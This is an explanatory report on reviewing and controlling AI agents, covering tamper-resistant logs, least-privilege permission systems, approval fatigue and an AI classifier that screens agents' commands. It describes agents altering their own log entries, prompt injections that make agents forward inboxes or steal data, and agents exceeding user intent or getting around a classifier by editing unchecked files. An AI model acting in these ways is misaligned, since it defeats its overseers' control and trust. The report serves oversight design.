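Chan and colleagues suggested attaching an identifier to an agent's outputs, including its requests to other services. The identifier could point to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's goals and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. If someone reports that an agent is running a financial scam, a regulator could use the identifier on a transaction to find the agent's card, then ask the company operating it to investigate the agent or shut it down.

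OAuth is a widely used standard that lets software act on someone's account without the password, within permissions called scopes. A draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, treats an agent as an OAuth client that must present a token with suitable scopes for each request. A service that logged both the client and the user could distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

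Helper agents make actions harder to attribute. In 2024, Chan and colleagues wrote that there were no methods for telling when one agent had created another. Claude Code's traces now place a helper's actions under the action that started the helper, so a reviewer of those sessions can follow the work from one agent to the other.

### Keeping the record intact

Agents can be designed to record their own activities in detail, which may make their actions more transparent than those of human agents, according to *Governing AI Agents* (2025). But a record is weak evidence if the agent can edit it. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR found transcripts in which agents had altered entries.

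A company can reduce this risk by sending each log entry, as the agent works, to a separate system that the agent has no permission to change. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026) recommends storage where no one can alter entries once they arrive. Administrators of Claude Code can fix the destination of its logs so that individual developers can't redirect them. These measures protect entries after they are written, but they can't restore details that the software left out.

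Vaughan also suggests keeping a random 10% of the data for routine monitoring, because a team of 50 engineers produces a lot of it. A sample can reveal a frequent fault. If an agent makes the same mistake 22 times and each entry has a 10% chance of being kept, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9²² = 90%. But an investigator who needs the entry for one refund has only a 10% chance of finding it. Actions that move money or delete data therefore need a complete log, even if a sample is enough for the rest.

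Reviewers can check two separate logs against each other. Chan and colleagues point out that the company operating an agent can see all of the agent's outputs, while the provider of a tool sees only the requests to that tool. If a payment service recorded 40 refunds and the agent's log contains 38, the reviewer knows that two entries are missing from the agent's log.

Retention periods matter because some harm appears late. If the billing agent sets the wrong currency for an annual subscription in March and the customer notices only at the next renewal, an export of the past 180 days, like Anthropic's, would no longer contain the change. A company that saved regular exports could still find it. Chan and colleagues argue that logs may have to long outlast the agent, and that reviewers may need to combine the logs of several agents if one continued another's work.

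Keeping logs longer also exposes more people's information for longer. As agents take over more of a person's activities, the agents' logs become a detailed account of that person's life. In 2024, some companies already offered business customers language models that did not log inputs or outputs, though Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

Reviewers should be able to search and read records without changing them or operating the agent. Read-only access protects the evidence, and it protects reviewers from suspicion if an entry is later found missing. But read-only access can still reveal too much. Chan and colleagues recommend letting each reviewer see only as many records, in only as much detail, as a legitimate purpose requires. A reviewer of the billing agent could start with records that omit customers' names, then request the names for a few disputed charges.

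### What least-privilege systems gain and lose

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have only the permissions a task requires. Researchers have built several systems that apply it to agents, partly to limit the harm from prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent will read.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks in an email from Alice. An AI model writes an initial policy that allows the agent only to search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding permissions to read emails and post on Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name.

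One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error with the reason. The agent can then finish the user's original task.

A separate program uses formal logic to check whether each proposed policy would allow any call that the old one did not. Progent applies a narrower policy automatically, but a broader one needs approval. In the tests, 6% of the updates needed approval.

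On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The experiment imitated a careless user by approving every proposed expansion of the agents' permissions. When a person instead reviewed the initial policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

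A cruder defence, which could only allow or block a whole tool, stopped fewer attacks and caused more legitimate tasks to fail. It couldn't let an agent message one person but not another.

Progent's rules could also help a reviewer, because each decision follows mechanically from the policy and the tool call. A reviewer who has both can work out whether the software should have allowed the action. But the policy may change at any step, so the log has to record the version in force for each call.

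Benchmarks are simpler than most companies' work, and the results do not guarantee that a policy is right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users may also approve an expansion they should have refused.

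MiniScope sets an agent's permissions without asking an AI model to write the policy. It uses a service's OAuth scopes to work out which permissions include others, then calculates the smallest set that covers the agent's plan. This added 1–6% to the time agents took. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Zhu and colleagues measured how narrow the permissions were, the delay and the effort for users, but not how many tasks agents could no longer complete.

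They also compared the permissions ChatGPT and Claude requested for outside services with those their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. It could change and delete emails, although the interface described its functions as read-only. A reviewer who relied on that description would have underestimated what the connector could do. Claude requested no excess permissions for Gmail, but its Google Drive connection included an optional permission to modify and delete files. The companies may have changed these settings since the paper appeared in December 2025.

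A task may have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's paper does not discuss whether its solution is unique. Suppose one permission lets the billing agent read every invoice, and another lets it read and edit one customer's invoices. Either would let it read the invoice it needs, and neither includes the other. A reviewer who reads that an agent had "least privilege" therefore still needs the list of its permissions.

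Checking each call can also miss permissions that last too long. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising individual calls from keeping permissions minimal for as long as they last. The billing agent might use its access properly during the repair and then keep it for months. To notice this, a reviewer needs to know when the agent gained and lost each permission, as well as which calls it made.

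Excess permissions seem to be fairly common. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are packages that extend what an agent can do, and confirmed that 6,590 of them, or about 10%, could take actions beyond the user's task. In tests, its restrictions cut these actions by 88.56%, and the agents could still complete their legitimate tasks.

### When rules are too tight

A rule that blocks necessary work can make the work harder to review. If the agent can't finish a task, an employee may do it by hand or use another tool, and the agent's log won't include that work.

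In Progent's tests, agents completed more tasks when their policies could expand during the work than when the initial policy stayed fixed. In the example of Alice's email, the agent needed permissions that nobody could have predicted from the user's request alone. The experiment did not examine what people would do with the unfinished tasks, so it doesn't measure how often work moves elsewhere.

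Very detailed rules may also annoy users. Zhu and colleagues kept MiniScope's permissions fairly coarse because they feared people would start approving everything without reading it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging authorization systems by how many attacks they stop, how often they block legitimate actions, how much effort they require from users and whether they preserve an audit record.

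### One repair under three sets of permissions

The invented billing job shows how these choices combine. The company has 40,000 customers, and the job stopped at the faulty currency code, leaving 1,200 of them uncharged. Somebody has to correct the code and rerun the job for those customers only. The next day, 30 customers complain that they have paid twice.

**Broad permissions.** The agent can run any program without asking, and it uses the account of an engineer who is also working that night. The log omits the commands. A reviewer can tell that the agent ran 14 programs in 20 minutes and that the payment service charged 30 customers twice, but not which program caused the extra charges, whether the agent or the engineer started it, or whether the agent looked at anyone's card details.

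With narrow permissions, the agent has its own account and can read the job's error log and the affected billing records, without card numbers. It must ask before correcting a currency code or running the job for a list of customers, and a deny rule blocks any attempt to run the job for everyone. The log includes the details of each call.

This time, the reviewer can see that the agent tried to run the job for all 40,000 customers and that the rule stopped it. The agent then asked to correct one code, and the engineer approved. Finally, it asked to run the job for a list of 1,200 customers, and the engineer approved that too. The reviewer compares the list with the payment service's records and finds that the list included 30 customers who had already paid and left out 30 who had not. The reviewer knows what caused the double charges and who approved the list, but not how carefully the engineer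 read it.

Suppose the agent's permissions are too tight, and it can only read the error log. It reports the faulty code and stops. With 1,200 payments outstanding, the engineer completes the repair from a shared administrator account whose commands nobody logs. The reviewer can establish that the agent changed nothing, and can see from the payment service's records that 30 customers paid twice. But the list of customers is lost, and there is no proof of who ran the job.

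The agent's log is complete in this last case, but it covers little of the repair. If the work took ten steps and the agent performed one, the reviewer can see 10% of it. Suppose a mistake is equally likely at each step and the reviewer notices 90% of the mistakes they can see. The reviewer's chance of finding a given mistake is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, compared with 90% if the log covered all ten steps. If the agent had been allowed to propose the correction and the new run for the engineer to approve, the log would have included both.

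## How well people review an agent's requests for permission

A logged approval, like the engineer's in the billing repair, is good evidence of review only if the request contained enough information to judge the action and the reviewer was still paying attention.

### What a permission prompt leaves out

When a coding agent asks for permission, the prompt usually shows the command to be run, which may reveal little about its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports the paper examined, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some had both problems).

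*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) lists four things that a conventional permission prompt omits: the details of the call, the policy that applies, the agent's earlier actions, and the combined consequence of those actions. Suppose an agent asks to read a customer list and, an hour later, to upload a file to an outside website. Each request might be acceptable alone, but a person who sees only the second may not realise that the file contains the customer list.

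Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One interviewee had approved an action, but the agent did something different from what the interviewee expected. In the survey, 62.6% had doubts about whether agents' actions matched the agents' descriptions of them.

### What approval rates can and cannot prove

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic considers this a sign of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many routine requests, though it accepts that most of the requests were probably safe.

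A high approval rate alone does not prove that a reviewer is inattentive. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous. A careful reviewer refuses those 5 and another 25 that are harmless but unwanted. A careless reviewer refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of the requests, but the careful reviewer catches all 5 dangerous ones, while the careless reviewer usually catches none.

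Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had nearly as broad rules for running languages such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

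Surveys also suggest that attention fades. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of working faster. These habits are self-reported, so people may pay less attention than they say.

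Developers who check an agent's code carefully do not necessarily check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the others was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking actions matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

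Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how long and how often people had used agents. The survey cannot explain the difference, and its respondents were not a representative sample.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

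Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions.

One explanation is that a plan is easier to judge. It describes the work in ordinary language, at a moment when the user is thinking about the task, and a single decision can change everything that follows. Wu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they asked developers why they intervened in an agent's work, 65% chose a misunderstanding of the task or a wrong direction, while 34% chose a risky or destructive command. A user can notice a wrong direction by reading a plan, but often can't from a single command.

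However, a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design or want to add a detail, which has little to do with safety. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands. The 39% figure therefore suggests that people engage with plans, but does not establish that they detect more dangers in them.

Reviewing plans would also miss any dangerous step the agent adds later. An agent with an approved plan to "remove old test data" could still choose the wrong folder when it writes the command. Reviewing a plan is a good way to check the agent's goal and approach, but its individual actions need a separate check.

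### One dangerous command in each session

To test people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the command.

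The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The AI classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that it allowed. The other two figures in the table come from subtraction.

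| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, a tester and the classifier would have caught 943 commands (89.6%), hardly more than the classifier alone. People caught only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, so a tired person would add little as a second check.

Every tester could see the dangerous command, but the detection rate was only 13.6%, so access to the evidence was not enough to ensure detection.

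The exact numbers call for caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and paid for the study. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Real developers would have to be more than six times as good as these testers to match the classifier, so a moderate bias would not reverse the result.

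The fall from 17% to 5% is a less certain measure of fatigue. People who click through requests quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so some of the difference may come from who was still being tested.

Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this study. This matters because refusing everything would have caught every dangerous command. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports separately that an earlier version of auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic's employees were using.

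### How the classifier decides

Claude Code's auto mode became the default on 14 August 2026 for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had set another default. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Most users who never change their settings will therefore see far fewer permission prompts.

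According to Anthropic's engineering post, the agent can read and search files without the classifier checking those actions. It can also edit files within the project folder unchecked, because the user can review and undo those changes later. Narrow allow rules still apply, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. The classifier checks the remaining actions, including most shell commands and requests to outside services.

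It works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. The second reasons more carefully about anything the first flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But in a small set of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

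The classifier looks for actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or aimed outside the user's environment, then checks whether the user authorised them. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but gave too much weight to something the user had said. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting its history.

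When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends instead.

### What the classifier sees

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages, which might otherwise persuade the classifier that a deletion was safe because the user had "implicitly approved it earlier". It also removes the results of tool calls, to keep out malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file.

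This is a form of blinding, and Anthropic tested whether it helped. When the classifier could also read the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on cases where agents had overstepped. When it could read only the tool calls, without the user's words, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested, so the user's words were useful evidence.

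The drawback is that the classifier sometimes cannot tell where a detail came from. If an agent requests permission to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or invented it.

This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that monitors do better when they can read a model's chain of thought, because those monitors had a different task. They had to work out what a model had done or why, and its reasoning is often direct evidence of that. The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised an action, and the agent's claim to have permission is weak evidence. Anthropic regards the two kinds of check as complementary, since each can catch problems the other misses.

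Giving the classifier more context was more useful. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by adding information such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work, along with rules for handling sensitive data. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

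The same command can be routine or harmful depending on its context. For example, a command that sends code to a team's repository is ordinary work if the repository is private, but could cause a serious leak if it is public. A person who sees only the command may not know which they are approving.

### How well the evidence holds up

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions, and "serious" meant at least as bad as deleting records from a live database.

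These sessions were not a random sample, because they came only from accounts that had agreed to share data and users chose their own permission mode. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, an engineer at the software company Gusto says he leaves auto mode when he works on live systems. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm.

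Suppose, as an invented example, that serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that involve live systems and 1% of those that don't, whatever the permission mode. If 60% of manual sessions and 15% of auto mode sessions involve live systems, the rates of serious harm would be 6.4% in manual mode and about 2.4% in auto mode. That is almost exactly the gap Anthropic found, even though auto mode prevented nothing. Anthropic's comparison of the two modes is therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands.

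An independent test found that auto mode could perform much worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling "my stale job" when several jobs had similar names. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and 115 (81%) went through. The classifier never examined 51 of these because they were edits to files within the project. It allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions it did examine (about 70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones.

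Anthropic exempts edits to files in the project folder from the classifier's checks because users can review them later, but this leaves a gap. In one example, the classifier blocks a command to cancel a job the user did not mean, but the agent can get the same result by deleting that job from a file in the folder. Later review works better for program code than for a file that controls live work.

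Ji and colleagues stress that their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the tasks to be hard. They also tested an earlier version of auto mode. They had no human reviewers, so people might have done even worse on the same tasks. Still, the results suggest that the 89% in Anthropic's experiment applies to clearly dangerous commands and may not extend to requests whose danger depends on what the user meant.

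In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

Those claims rest partly on a test by the outside company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But on average, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when permission checks were bypassed, so auto mode could reduce that rate very little.

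Willison gives an example that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. A malicious software package contains instructions for the agent to download some "model files" before running its tests, and the download tool steals the user's data. Each step looks like a normal part of the job. He would rather find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Such a limit does not depend on a person or a classifier noticing the attack, but it can prevent useful work.

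### Whether better prompts help

Reducing the number of prompts would probably not be enough. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so the content of the prompt may matter as well.

People reviewed requests better in an experiment with prompts in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Each prompt explained the action in everyday words, including any recipient or amount of money. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of the unauthorised ones.

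Plain wording may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's 13.6%, but the tests differed in other ways. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were unauthorised, so they had less time to tire and more reason to stay alert. Whether to approve some of the actions also depended on personal preference. For example, most people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for one.

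A second group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unauthorised actions. Most of the unauthorised actions that went ahead did so because a person approved them when asked. The group still felt about as much in control as those who had approved every action.

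For a third group, an AI model allowed routine actions and passed the rest to the person. It passed on all seven unauthorised actions, but people still approved 46% of them. Auto mode returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, so people could wrongly approve actions there too.

More explanation from the agent does not necessarily help reviewers either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that browses the web. In the first, one participant believed the agent's log, which said it had added three items to a shopping basket, although the basket contained only two. In ten of twelve attempts to compare the prices of aquarium tickets, the person and the agent got the wrong answer.

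The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. People found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Like Anthropic's classifier, they seem to have judged less well when a plausible account distracted them from the result.

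The final design set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The study had few participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

Giving people something concrete to inspect may help more. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who examined diffs (line-by-line comparisons of a file before and after a change) were less likely to approve actions without scrutiny for four of the seven types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Careful people may be more likely both to examine diffs and to scrutinize requests, so it would take an experiment to establish whether showing diffs makes reviewers more careful.

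Organisations could test such designs by adapting Anthropic's method, occasionally replacing a prompt with one that looks dangerous but does nothing, and counting how many people refuse it. Including some unusual but harmless requests would show whether a new design helps people recognise danger or just makes them refuse more often.
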